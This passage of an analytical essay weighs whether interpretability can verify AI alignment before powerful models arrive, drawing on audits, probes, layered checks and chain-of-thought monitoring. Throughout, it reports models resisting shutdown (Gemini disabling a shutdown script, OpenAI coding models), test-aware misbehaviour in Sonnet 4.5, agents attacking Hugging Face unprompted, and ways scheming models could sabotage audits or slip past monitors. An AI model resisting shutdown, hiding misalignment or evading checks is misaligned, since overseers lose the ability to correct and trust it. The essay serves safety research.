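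Providing meaningful signal is a much lower bar than reliably detecting most problems, and a single discovery that behavioural tests had missed would arguably meet it. Even so, Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it could achieve the interpretability parts of the assessment, compared with high confidence for the rest, partly because applying interpretability to a new frontier model might take longer than the time available before release.

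Even mature methods could still take too long to apply to each new model, which is a more ordinary timing problem than the one in Amodei's essay. Researchers train an autoencoder or a verbaliser on the model they want to study, then have to interpret the results. If this takes three months and the developer releases a model every two months, the analysis of each model will be finished after its successor is released.

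A revision on 10 July clarified when Anthropic had to update the public Constitution but did not change the interpretability targets. On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all recent system cards included interpretability evidence. It had also tested its alignment arguments with model organisms and published the findings, "though not as extensively as we had intended".

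The goal also included checking a sample of the training data and rewards for conflicts with the Constitution. Anthropic did this at first but stopped doing it routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. A later repeat of the check flagged nothing.

Anthropic did much of what it had planned, and the Mythos Preview assessment gives reasonable support for the claim that internal methods added something. But the shortage of tests on deliberately flawed models matters for verification, because such tests are the main way to estimate how many flawed models an audit misses. Including more interpretability in the system cards can't make up for this shortage, since it doesn't measure how often the tools fail.

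Anthropic said it retired the goal because it wants to reflect on which goals are most effective for alignment, and it promised to publish more about its thinking. It gave no new date for the unfinished red-teaming. The only specific commitment it kept was to update the public Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on a new version.

In the roadmap, Anthropic (2026) still considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that include AI itself. It also still expects to be carrying out systematic alignment audits consistently by then. As of the October revision, the roadmap had no dated alignment goal before then.

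### Whether developers will wait

The third premise is about what companies do, and the evidence for it is mixed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's policy sets no condition that a model must meet before release. He reads it as saying that Anthropic will keep pace with its competitors even when a release might be unsafe, unless it has a significant lead. Anthropic argues that the world could end up less safe if careful developers paused while careless ones continued. That may be true, but a developer who accepts this argument has a reason not to wait for a slow verification method.

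However, Anthropic did restrict Mythos Preview to selected partners, largely because of its hacking abilities, so developers evidently can hold back a model from the public. In that case, tests of the model's behaviour could demonstrate the danger. It is harder to hold back a model that looks safe in every test when only an audit of its internals remains.

A company can also use a model internally while it waits to release it. Under the retired goal, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy, could approve temporary internal use before an audit was complete, and Anthropic said this would usually happen. The company then had to finish the audit and seek another approval within a reasonable period. But during that period, a model doing AI research inside the company could sabotage safety work or influence its successors. The third premise is therefore stronger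 for internal use than for public release.

### The value of unfinished methods

Amodei replies to the worry about timing partly by arguing that incomplete progress still helps, because each advance lets researchers diagnose more problems and so improves the odds of success. He is right that it helps, since a clean result from even an imperfect audit is some evidence of alignment, but this doesn't fully answer the worry.

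However, partial progress is safe only if developers know how limited it is. Suppose that a company sees a 10 per cent chance that its model is misaligned, and will use the model only if a clean audit brings that below 3 per cent. If the company correctly believes that its audit misses half of misaligned models, a clean result lowers the chance only to 5.5 per cent (with the false alarm rate used earlier), and it holds the model back. If it wrongly believes that the audit misses only a tenth, it uses the model, thinking the risk is 1.2 per cent when it is actually 5.5 per cent. Without any audit, it would have held the model back. Measuring the miss rate therefore becomes more important as the tools appear to improve, and work on this fell short of Anthropic's plan.

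A method that arrives late can also be useful. If researchers learn in 2031 how to detect a certain kind of deception, they can examine models in use since 2028 and withdraw any that fail. That isn't much help if a model has already done irreversible harm or passed its goals on to the models that replaced it, but many failures are less drastic.

Interpretability can therefore be useful even if it doesn't mature in time, but a plan to rely on it for verification still needs the mature version.

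### Buying time

On Amodei's dates, the one- or two-year lead he hoped export controls would provide might fall well short. If very powerful systems arrive in 2027 and the interpretability "MRI" in 2030, developers would need a three-year lead, and if the MRI takes until 2035, they would need eight. A two-year lead would be enough only if the gap were shorter, for example if powerful systems arrived in 2029 and the MRI in 2031.

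He also doubted that companies would use the time. In a footnote, he compared slowing AI down against market pressure to trying to stop a freight train with your toe. He thought that truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown barely possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. This is a problem for the plan, because interpretability needs more time, and the evidence required to get that time is supposed to come from interpretability.

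In September 2026, Amodei changed his mind and called for slowing the improvement of AI capabilities. His reasons were that AI plays a growing part in building its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. People could observe both without interpretability, which fits Redwood Research's argument that evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioural to persuade anyone.

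He now thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants the time for interpretability, as well as better operations, alignment, and testing. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much better subjects. In particular, they give interpretability researchers examples of misbehaviour that nobody planted, which researchers have badly lacked.

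His plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. But the evaluators only check whether a company is keeping its promises, so they don't give researchers more time to develop interpretability until a company has promised to slow down.

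The response so far is encouraging from the companies but much less so from governments. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a post in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's state-run Global Times described the plan as an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Alberto concluded that it wouldn't happen. Amodei points to two later developments, a US hotline with China for reporting incidents and a White House accord that encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators, but neither limits the pace of AI development. Anthropic has given itself until 15 January 2027 to publish a policy proposal targeting that pace or explain why it decided not to.

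Others think Amodei is asking for too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) speaks for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even allowing for companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he expects international coordination to be necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He does say Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

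Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long the delay should be. Amodei thinks that a year or two could make a large difference to the risk, while Lifland wants high confidence that superintelligent AI is aligned. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that the right choices can make the risks very small. For verification, Amodei's own forecast of when the MRI will be ready is closer to Lifland's timescale than to a year or two, unless research speeds up.

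### Letting AI systems do the research

Interpretability research might speed up a great deal. AI systems already label features, sort suspicious transcripts and run audits, and developers hope these systems will soon invent better methods too. The best evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), an August study from Anthropic's fellows programme. It tested whether AI agents could find ways to train out ten kinds of failure, including deception. The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve a model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving its general abilities.

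The agents' best methods significantly reduced the failures. The improvements carried over to a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, to audits of the model's behaviour in longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to devise a method in a single attempt, and their methods did worse. The agents did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas.

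The comparison shows that agents can do useful alignment research without much guidance when they can measure their progress on a benchmark. It doesn't show that they would beat a human team with several months and a chance to learn from failed experiments, because eight hours is very little time for research and the comparison uses the agents' best methods.

Anthropic's roadmap contains a similar result. The company built an automated system to find jailbreaks for the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, and compared it with the outside participants in its bug bounties. Across 24 pairs of a question and a classifier, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and tied once. It took one to two days, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

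Both successes are on problems where good answers are fairly easy to tell from bad ones, such as whether a jailbreak gets past the classifier. Interpretability has fewer tests like that, because researchers usually don't know what a feature represents. An automated researcher told to make features score better on the standard labelling test could succeed without learning anything about the model, since features from a network with random weights can score about as well as those from a trained one. Agents could instead try to improve audits of models with planted flaws, where the answers are known. They would probably get very good at finding flaws like the planted ones, but researchers would still have to show that real flaws were similar.

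The same AI systems can also speed up work on capabilities, and interpretability gains on capabilities only if it speeds up more. Suppose that at the present pace the MRI is five years away and models that need it are two years away. If AI makes interpretability research *a* times faster and capabilities research *b* times faster, the MRI arrives first only if 5/*a* is less than 2/*b*, which means *a* must be more than 2.5 times *b*.

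| Speed-up of interpretability | Speed-up of capabilities | Years until the MRI | Years until models need it | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 times | 3 times | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 2 times | 5 times | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| 5 times | 2 times | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

If automating research speeds up interpretability and AI capabilities equally, it doesn't change which comes first, but it does shorten the gap between them. If the gap shrinks from three years to one, a one-year slowdown becomes just long enough to close it. Automating research and slowing AI development are therefore more promising together than either is alone, as long as the slowdown applies only to capabilities, not safety research.

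Current allocations of computing power don't favour safety research. Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*, a Greek news story on figures that Anthropic published in September 2026, reports that about 6 per cent of the company's research and development computing power went to safety work. Claude was leading about 26 per cent of research and development tasks, with people supervising. Interpretability needs less computing power than training a new model does, so 6 per cent may allow more progress than it seems to. But these figures are no evidence that AI is speeding up safety research two and a half times as much as everything else.

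### Tools built by models that nobody has verified

Developers want interpretability because they can't be sure that a model is trustworthy. If they use that model, or one like it, to build the interpretability tools, their confidence in the tools depends on their confidence in the model. A misaligned model could build a tool that detects every flaw except its own.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. It describes sabotage by a scheming agent as one way the plan could fail. The agents and the people working with them might also not find a solution, but then they would at least know that they had failed. The paper concentrates on the less obvious danger that honest agents might produce research that looks compelling but contains critical errors that neither they nor people notice. Much alignment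 research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, so nobody has a reliable way to catch such errors, and developers could become confident in a model that isn't aligned.

The charge of circularity doesn't rule out all contributions from untrusted models. People can test a detector without trusting its builder by trying it on flawed models that they made themselves and kept secret from the builder. Developers can also give the research to a model that has been in use for a long time and is too weak to plan elaborate sabotage. Anthropic, for instance, rated the risk of sabotage from Opus 4.6 as very low on grounds that had little to do with interpretability. If such a model helps build tools for checking a somewhat stronger one, the argument isn't circular, because developers are relying on evidence that they already had.

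These precautions work better against sabotage than against honest mistakes. Tests on secret model organisms can't reveal an error that the tests' designers share, such as a wrong idea of what natural deception looks like. Adding more AI reviewers may not help either. Three copies of the same model might all miss the same 10 per cent of serious errors, whereas three independent reviewers who each miss 10 per cent would together miss only 0.1 per cent.

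Errors can also accumulate over several generations of models. If each handover from one generation to the next had a 5 per cent chance of introducing a serious error that nobody noticed, the chance of five handovers without such an error would be 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. To keep the total chance below 0.1 per cent across all five, the chance at each handover would have to be below about 0.02 per cent. The real figures are unknown, and later generations might correct earlier mistakes or build on them.

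When time is short, it is especially important for a developer to know whether the tools are ready. A developer who knows they aren't can hold a model back or ask governments for more time. But a developer will see no reason to do either if faulty automated research has convinced it that the tools are ready.

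## How researchers lowered their expectations and what role they now propose

Researchers who pursue ambitious interpretability try to reverse-engineer a model fully or almost fully. Those who pursue pragmatic interpretability use any method that measurably helps with a chosen task, even if most of the model stays unexplained. For the question about Dallas, an ambitious researcher would want every step that leads to "Austin", including the direct connections and the minor habits. A pragmatic researcher would first ask what the explanation was for, and might settle for a probe.

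The difference matters for verification because a nearly complete account of a model would be the best evidence that nothing in the model is wrong. Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to produce such an account during 2025.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan, Nanda and colleagues published a test of whether sparse autoencoders were useful. They reasoned that if autoencoders were ever going to help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should already help with some easier task that people could describe without mentioning interpretability.

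The researchers chose the task of detecting harmful intent in a user's request, even when a jailbreak disguises it. A detector is of little use unless it also works on jailbreaks that were not in its training data. The researchers expected autoencoders to help with this. An ordinary probe can use every number in the activations, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, whereas a probe built from a few meaningful autoencoder features should rely only on the relevant concepts.

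They used Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. Some were harmful requests, including versions with four jailbreaks. Others were harmless, including some that only looked harmful because they asked the model to do something innocent with an offensive text, such as count its words. A further 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and included two new jailbreaks and two new innocent tasks. A harmful request kept its label even if a jailbreak got the model to comply.

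The score was the chance that a probe would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on its training prompts and 0.999 on the new set. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training prompts well. Probes that used about 20 features fit them well and also worked on fresh prompts of the same kinds, but did distinctly worse on the new set. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

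One reason was that the autoencoder lost relevant information. When the researchers trained ordinary probes on the rebuilt activations, the score fell by less than 0.003 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on the new set, or 0.039 with the retrained autoencoder. Testing only on familiar prompts would barely have revealed the loss. Another possible reason is that the model has no single concept of harmful intent, only many smaller concepts that an ordinary probe can combine. The researchers couldn't tell how much each explanation contributed.

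The autoencoder did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the two groups of prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers corrected the data, which also kept the ordinary probe from learning the same accidental pattern, so the comparison slightly understates the autoencoder's contribution.

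Kantamneni and colleagues, working in parallel on a much larger collection of datasets, came to a similar conclusion. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), they call the advantages reported in earlier work "illusory". Some of their own early results had also favoured autoencoders, but the advantage disappeared when they compared autoencoders with stronger alternatives. They could also use simpler methods to find accidental patterns in datasets.

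These results count against sparse autoencoders but not against reading a model's internals, since the winning method, a probe, did that too. They also provide little evidence about detecting deception. The probe learned to detect what the user wanted, rather than what the model intended, from thousands of reliably labeled prompts. Researchers have no comparable data for scheming models, which is why autoencoders seemed so promising for that problem, since they need no labels.

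Google DeepMind's team stopped prioritizing fundamental research on autoencoders but kept them as a tool. The researchers say this experiment alone wouldn't have made them change course. Other groups had reported disappointing results from using autoencoders to steer models and remove knowledge from them. Smith and colleagues argue that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't have been so hard to find convincing tasks on which they worked better than other methods.

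### What Nanda gave up and what he kept

Nanda had entered the field four or five years earlier with much higher hopes. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had thought researchers might understand everything important in a model. In one of his early projects, he examined the weights of a small network trained to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network had learned an unexpected method based on trigonometric identities, and he worked out the whole algorithm. He thought this kind of analysis had a low but worthwhile chance of working for large models too.

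By May 2025, Nanda had much lower hopes for interpretability. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), he called it "a layer in a defence-in-depth strategy", meaning one of several imperfect safeguards used together. He still wanted people to invest in it, partly because it could help with systems that are powerful but not yet superintelligent. Even for those systems, it was probably not his first choice, because he thought monitoring the chain of thought was an easier way to make progress.

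In the interview, published in September, he extended this to the original scientific ambition. Interviewer Rob Wiblin summarised his message by saying that the most ambitious vision of the field was "probably dead". Nanda no longer expected anyone to understand a model so fully that the part left unexplained would be too small to contain deception. He didn't think any other method could provide a guarantee either, and compared this to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you. But he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" to seeing a high chance that it would be a medium one.

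He had also become "a big convert to probes", because they are simple and need little enough compute to run every time someone uses a model. He warned that people would be more impressed by the 99.9 per cent result than they should be. Attackers had not yet had much chance to try defeating such probes.

Nanda also learned how easily researchers can mislead themselves. In one well-known experiment, researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave train directions to Rome, as if the new fact had replaced the old one. But if someone mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model also answered "Rome". The edit had overridden the old fact without deleting it. He now trusts a technique more if it does a practical task better than the alternatives, for example by finding a model's hidden goal sooner.

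### The pragmatic programme

His team made this its general approach. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains that progress towards full reverse-engineering had disappointed the team. Larger autoencoders still left significant errors. When researchers disable one component of a model, others compensate, an effect called self-repair, so an important component can look unimportant. Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now mattered most, such as long chains of reasoning and using software tools.

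The team also thinks it chose the wrong measure of success. It had spent much of 2024 trying to make autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately from fewer features. The error fell, but nobody knew how low it needed to be or what a lower error would make possible.

The team now starts with a safety goal and chooses a task that can show progress towards it on current models. It tries the simplest methods first and develops new ones only if those fail. The team's main example is Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, but the model was also much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from recognising tests, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8 per cent of cases. The best steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders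 did no better.

The case shows that researchers can improve a test without understanding much of the model. The 8 per cent figure is uncertain because the steering direction might have contained misaligned concepts and so caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind doesn't believe this happened but thinks it is important to check.

In another case, the team investigated a model's behaviour without needing its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a test where it would be shut down before it could finish, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model always complied. In later work by another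 group, some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with that instruction, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

Because of such cases, the researchers also no longer assume that working with a model's internals is inherently more rigorous. They still use autoencoders to discover things that nobody thought to look for, and they accept that full reverse-engineering might succeed with enough time. But they want reverse-engineering to be one approach among several, and they think it should be judged on the same tasks as the others. Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction, as Lindsey's December 2026 update describes.

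### The case for persisting

A few days after Google DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older goal in a personal capacity. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he compares pragmatic methods to finding a software bug by having the program print a few values at a time. Each experiment provides little information, and programmers can easily build a false picture from it. A debugger lets them watch the program run, and often shows that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks a full understanding of a model would similarly help to distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, for example when a model may or may not be scheming.

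His other argument is that if researchers know why a safety method works, they can better predict when it will stop working in future models. Finding a steering direction that happens to suppress test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 doesn't help them predict whether it will work in its successors. This is a strong argument for ambitious work if the goal is verification, which has to cover situations that nobody has tested.

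Gao also argues that ambitious researchers can measure their progress. They can write explanations of when each feature should be active, replace the real activations with those the explanations predict, and see whether the model still performs well. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers have devised. Gao takes this to mean that the measures leave plenty of room for progress, but the result is less encouraging for a developer who needs to audit a model soon.

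Weaker measures do show progress. In 2022 researchers explained how a small model completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. Their circuit used more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 channels, and it left out other parts of the model. Gao's team has since found circuits with about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviour of roughly similar complexity. Someone can often fully understand one of these circuits in a day.

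But the team found these circuits in new models that it had trained to have few connections, so the circuits don't explain models that people already use. Gao hopes to apply the method to existing models eventually. He thinks a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, is plausible and would teach researchers how to approach GPT-2. He concedes that full understanding may be impossible.

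In the comments on Gao's post, one reader argued that answering even a single question about a model with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model changes the answer. The reader didn't see why Gao should call the work ambitious if he only wanted answers that were more robust than those of pragmatic methods.

Another commenter replied that pragmatic methods can ultimately achieve less. Once developers act on a signal from a model's internals, the commenter argued, they put pressure on the model to hide it, whereas a deeper understanding might let them correct the cause. The commenter thought existing approaches could produce useful results given ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. That is a reasonable case for funding the research, but it doesn't give developers a way to verify the alignment of the next few generations of models.

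### Usefulness and understanding

Pragmatic interpretability has also drawn criticism for undermining its own purpose. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post by Yogesh from May 2026, describes two scoreboards that pragmatic researchers intend to use. One records whether they learned something real about how a model works, and the other whether they improved a chosen measure, such as the rate of deception. Yogesh expects them to end up relying on the second, because an improved number is easier to recognise than a gain in understanding. They would then do the extra work of studying internals, get worse results on the measure than easier black-box methods, and drop projects that were teaching them something.

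This could easily happen to work on verification. Suppose one probe detects 95 per cent of the deceptive answers in a test set, but nobody knows what it responds to, while another detects 85 per cent and researchers understand why. The first probe is better by the second scoreboard, but a developer might be wiser to choose the second probe for a model unlike those in the test set.

Google DeepMind's partial answer is that a task can test understanding directly. For example, its researchers had claimed that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply, which anyone can check. The team also admits that a task can stop testing what it was meant to test. A lie detector that only recognises thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception.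 *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the new approach, calls this the main risk because it grows as researchers optimise for the task.

Yogesh cites natural language autoencoders, which put activations into words, as a failure by both standards, because they can invent claims and nobody can trace a description back to the part of the activations that produced it. Both criticisms are fair, and Anthropic acknowledges the problems. But the same tool helped auditing agents find a flaw that Anthropic had planted in a model, without access to the training data, so it is hard to call it a failure by the pragmatic standard.

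### The charge of wasted effort

Other critics had long doubted that the field deserved so much attention. In 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that for almost any safety purpose, people would probably do better without interpretability. He especially criticised the hope that researchers could list a model's features and check each for danger. For example, a feature that represents guns may belong to a dangerous model or to one that is good at recognising dangerous objects. He thought the dangerous properties were abilities such as hacking, which depend on many harmless-looking parts.

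Segerie complained that interpretability attracted too many newcomers. At one training programme for AI safety researchers in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects were on interpretability. Hackathons on the subject drew about three times as many participants as others. He wanted more of these newcomers to work on governance, demonstrations of danger and tests with adversarial inputs. He also feared that interpretability would give developers a false sense of control and that its discoveries would help them build more capable models.

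Segerie predicted that a developer would more likely find deception in a model through ordinary prompting than through interpretability. Later evidence partly supports him. The best tools in AuditBench, a set of 56 flawed models, were black-box ones, and Claude Mythos Preview's worst conduct was visible in its transcripts. However, researchers could estimate how often that model suspected it was being tested without saying so only by examining its internals.

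In a May 2025 AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott reviewed a decade of interpretability methods, from images generated in 2015 to show what activates a neuron to the sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind had just made a lower priority. They say each method excited researchers at first, but evidence later showed that it was unreliable or incomplete. They judge the returns from this research to be "roughly nonexistent". They would let some of it continue, but they recommend cutting the resources for mechanistic interpretability and planning on the assumption that it will fail.

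Their alternative, representation engineering, works from the top down with patterns across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather systems without following each molecule. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that a model often behaves much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the overall organisation matters more than any one component. They also argue that Amodei's MRI comparison supports their approach, since a real MRI scan shows which regions of a brain are active but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron.

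Potts considers it unfair to say that interpretability has led to no major innovations. He cites a 2013 method that helped researchers design a leading image classifier. He also cites the discovery of induction heads, which are components that continue repeated patterns in a text. This discovery led to better designs for some language models. Both benefits are real, but they are improvements in performance. Segerie had also cited induction heads, but as an example of interpretability helping capabilities, which he counted as a harm.

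Since Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay appeared, evidence from released models has supported their alternative more than the work they criticise. Researchers found the steering direction for Sonnet 4.5 by contrasting two prompts, a method close to representation engineering. Anthropic's findings about Mythos Preview came mostly from features, descriptions of activations and steering, rather than from tracing circuits. Looking inside models has therefore produced useful results since 2025, but few of them came from explaining a model's computation step by step.

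The field's small size also limits how much effort could be wasted. In 2025 Nanda put the field at a couple of hundred people, and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worked full-time on pragmatic interpretability. Whether those people would achieve more elsewhere depends as much on the alternatives as on interpretability.

### One layer among several

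Nanda would use several layers to improve the chance of catching misalignment and make deception riskier for a model, though he does not expect certainty. He suggests that before a model's release, researchers use interpretability to look for concerning thoughts and suppress the model's awareness of tests. During use, cheap probes could check for signs of sabotage, and after an incident, researchers could investigate whether the model meant harm or was confused. The probes have to be cheap because a monitor that doubled the cost of running a model would be very hard to justify commercially.

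How much an extra layer adds depends on which flaws it catches. Suppose that a behavioural audit and an internal audit each miss 20 per cent of flawed models. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two audits each miss 20 per cent of misaligned models and fail independently, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. If they fail on exactly the same models, the second audit catches nothing that the first missed, and together they still miss 20 per cent.

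The truth probably lies between these extremes, because some flaws may not show up in tests at all. If a model recognises every test and has no reason to plan anything harmful during one, neither audit will have any evidence of misalignment to find. The table assumes that both audits miss every model of this kind and that their failures on the rest are independent. Each audit still misses 20 per cent of misaligned models overall. The last column also assumes a 10 per cent initial chance of misalignment, and that each audit independently flags 5 per cent of aligned models by mistake.

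| Flawed models whose flaw never shows under test | Flawed models that both audits miss | Chance of misalignment after two clean results |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 7.4% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 1.3% |
| 15% | 15.3% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 2.4% |

A single clean audit would leave a 2.3 per cent chance, so in the bottom row the second audit makes a clean result slightly less reassuring. It catches no additional misaligned models and wrongly flags some additional aligned ones.

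With enough independent layers, a developer could in principle meet a demanding standard. Four independent audits of this quality would lower the chance of misalignment from 10 per cent to about 0.02 per cent, well below the 0.1 per cent that the hypothetical developer wanted, though they would also flag nearly one aligned model in five. But if 5 per cent of flawed models never show their flaw under test, the chance of misalignment after the same four audits would be about 0.7 per cent, and more audits of the same kind wouldn't reduce it. Whether layers can verify alignment therefore depends on how often they miss the same flawed models.

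### Whether the checks fail together

Nanda argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that methods that examine a model's internals can add a "de-correlated signal", meaning that they fail in different cases than behavioural tests do. He doesn't test this, but some independence is plausible because ordinary training doesn't directly reward a model for disguising its activations.

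Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest example of an internal method making up for a failure of behavioural tests, but the researchers used the two together. They still had to observe the steered model's behaviour, so neither method would have covered a situation missing from their tests.

AuditBench gives some indirect evidence about planted flaws. On the easiest models, an auditing agent with only chat missed the flaw in 59.8 per cent of runs, and white-box tools caught about 11 per cent of those misses. This average doesn't show whether the tools are weak but fail independently of chat, or are stronger but mostly fail in the same cases as chat.

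The results on the harder models are more worrying. Their extra training was meant to stop them confessing, which should affect what they say much more than what an internal tool can find. If the two kinds of check failed independently, the white-box tools should have kept their advantage, but adding them slightly lowered the agent's success. The agent may have used the tools badly, and it relied on conversation to follow up what they showed. That would still be a shared failure in practice, because an internal clue is of little use to a developer if the auditor can't make sense of it.

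In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues tried combining sparse autoencoders with other kinds of probe and found no combination that consistently beat the other probes alone. The autoencoders did better on a few datasets, but not predictably enough to help. These were classification tasks and every method used model internals, so the result doesn't settle whether internal and behavioural audits fail together. It does suggest that developers shouldn't count each new internal tool as another full, independent layer of checking.

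Researchers could measure the overlap directly. They would run a behavioural audit on a large set of flawed models, then give the ones it passed to a separate team that could use only internal tools. The share that the second team missed would be the conditional probability in the formula. If the behavioural audit missed 20 per cent of the flawed models, researchers would need about 500 to give the second team 100. The result would still apply only to planted flaws, and a flaw that never appears in testing is the hardest kind to plant and confirm.

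### The decline of written reasoning

In 2023 Segerie thought that the first AI systems able to plan a catastrophe would have to write out much of their reasoning, and that people could monitor this text far more easily than activations. Nanda argued similarly in 2025 that a model probably needs its chain of thought to store intermediate steps on tasks at the limit of its ability. This was a good argument for prioritizing written reasoning over internals, and the approach worked well for a time. For example, reading the chain of thought explained why Gemini resisted shutdown.

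Lindsey's evidence about GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2 suggests that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less dependable check. As models improve, they can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so Nanda's argument applies to fewer tasks.

Internal methods become more valuable as written reasoning becomes less reliable, even if the internal methods don't improve. Suppose a developer relies on behavioural tests, written reasoning and an internal audit, each of which misses 20 per cent of flawed models independently of the others. Together they miss 0.8 per cent. If the miss rate for written reasoning rises to 60 per cent, the combined rate rises to 2.4 per cent.

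| Miss rate for written reasoning | Missed without an internal audit | Missed with one | Reduction from the internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0% | 0.8% | 3.2 points |
| 60% | 12.0% | 2.4% | 9.6 points |

The internal audit is no more accurate than before, but it prevents three times as many misses. This doesn't fully compensate for the weaker layer. To bring the total miss rate back to 0.8 per cent, the audit's own miss rate would have to fall from 20 to about 7 per cent.

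The same trend could also make internal audits harder. A model that reasons silently has to carry out its plan in its activations, and the J-space experiments suggest that researchers may be able to read some of that. But researchers often check an internal tool's output against what the model wrote, and they lose that check when the model writes less. Developers may also move to models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, which would leave no written reasoning. Google DeepMind considers detecting deception in such models extremely important, but in December 2025 it thought productive work on the problem would be difficult because nobody knew what those models would look like.
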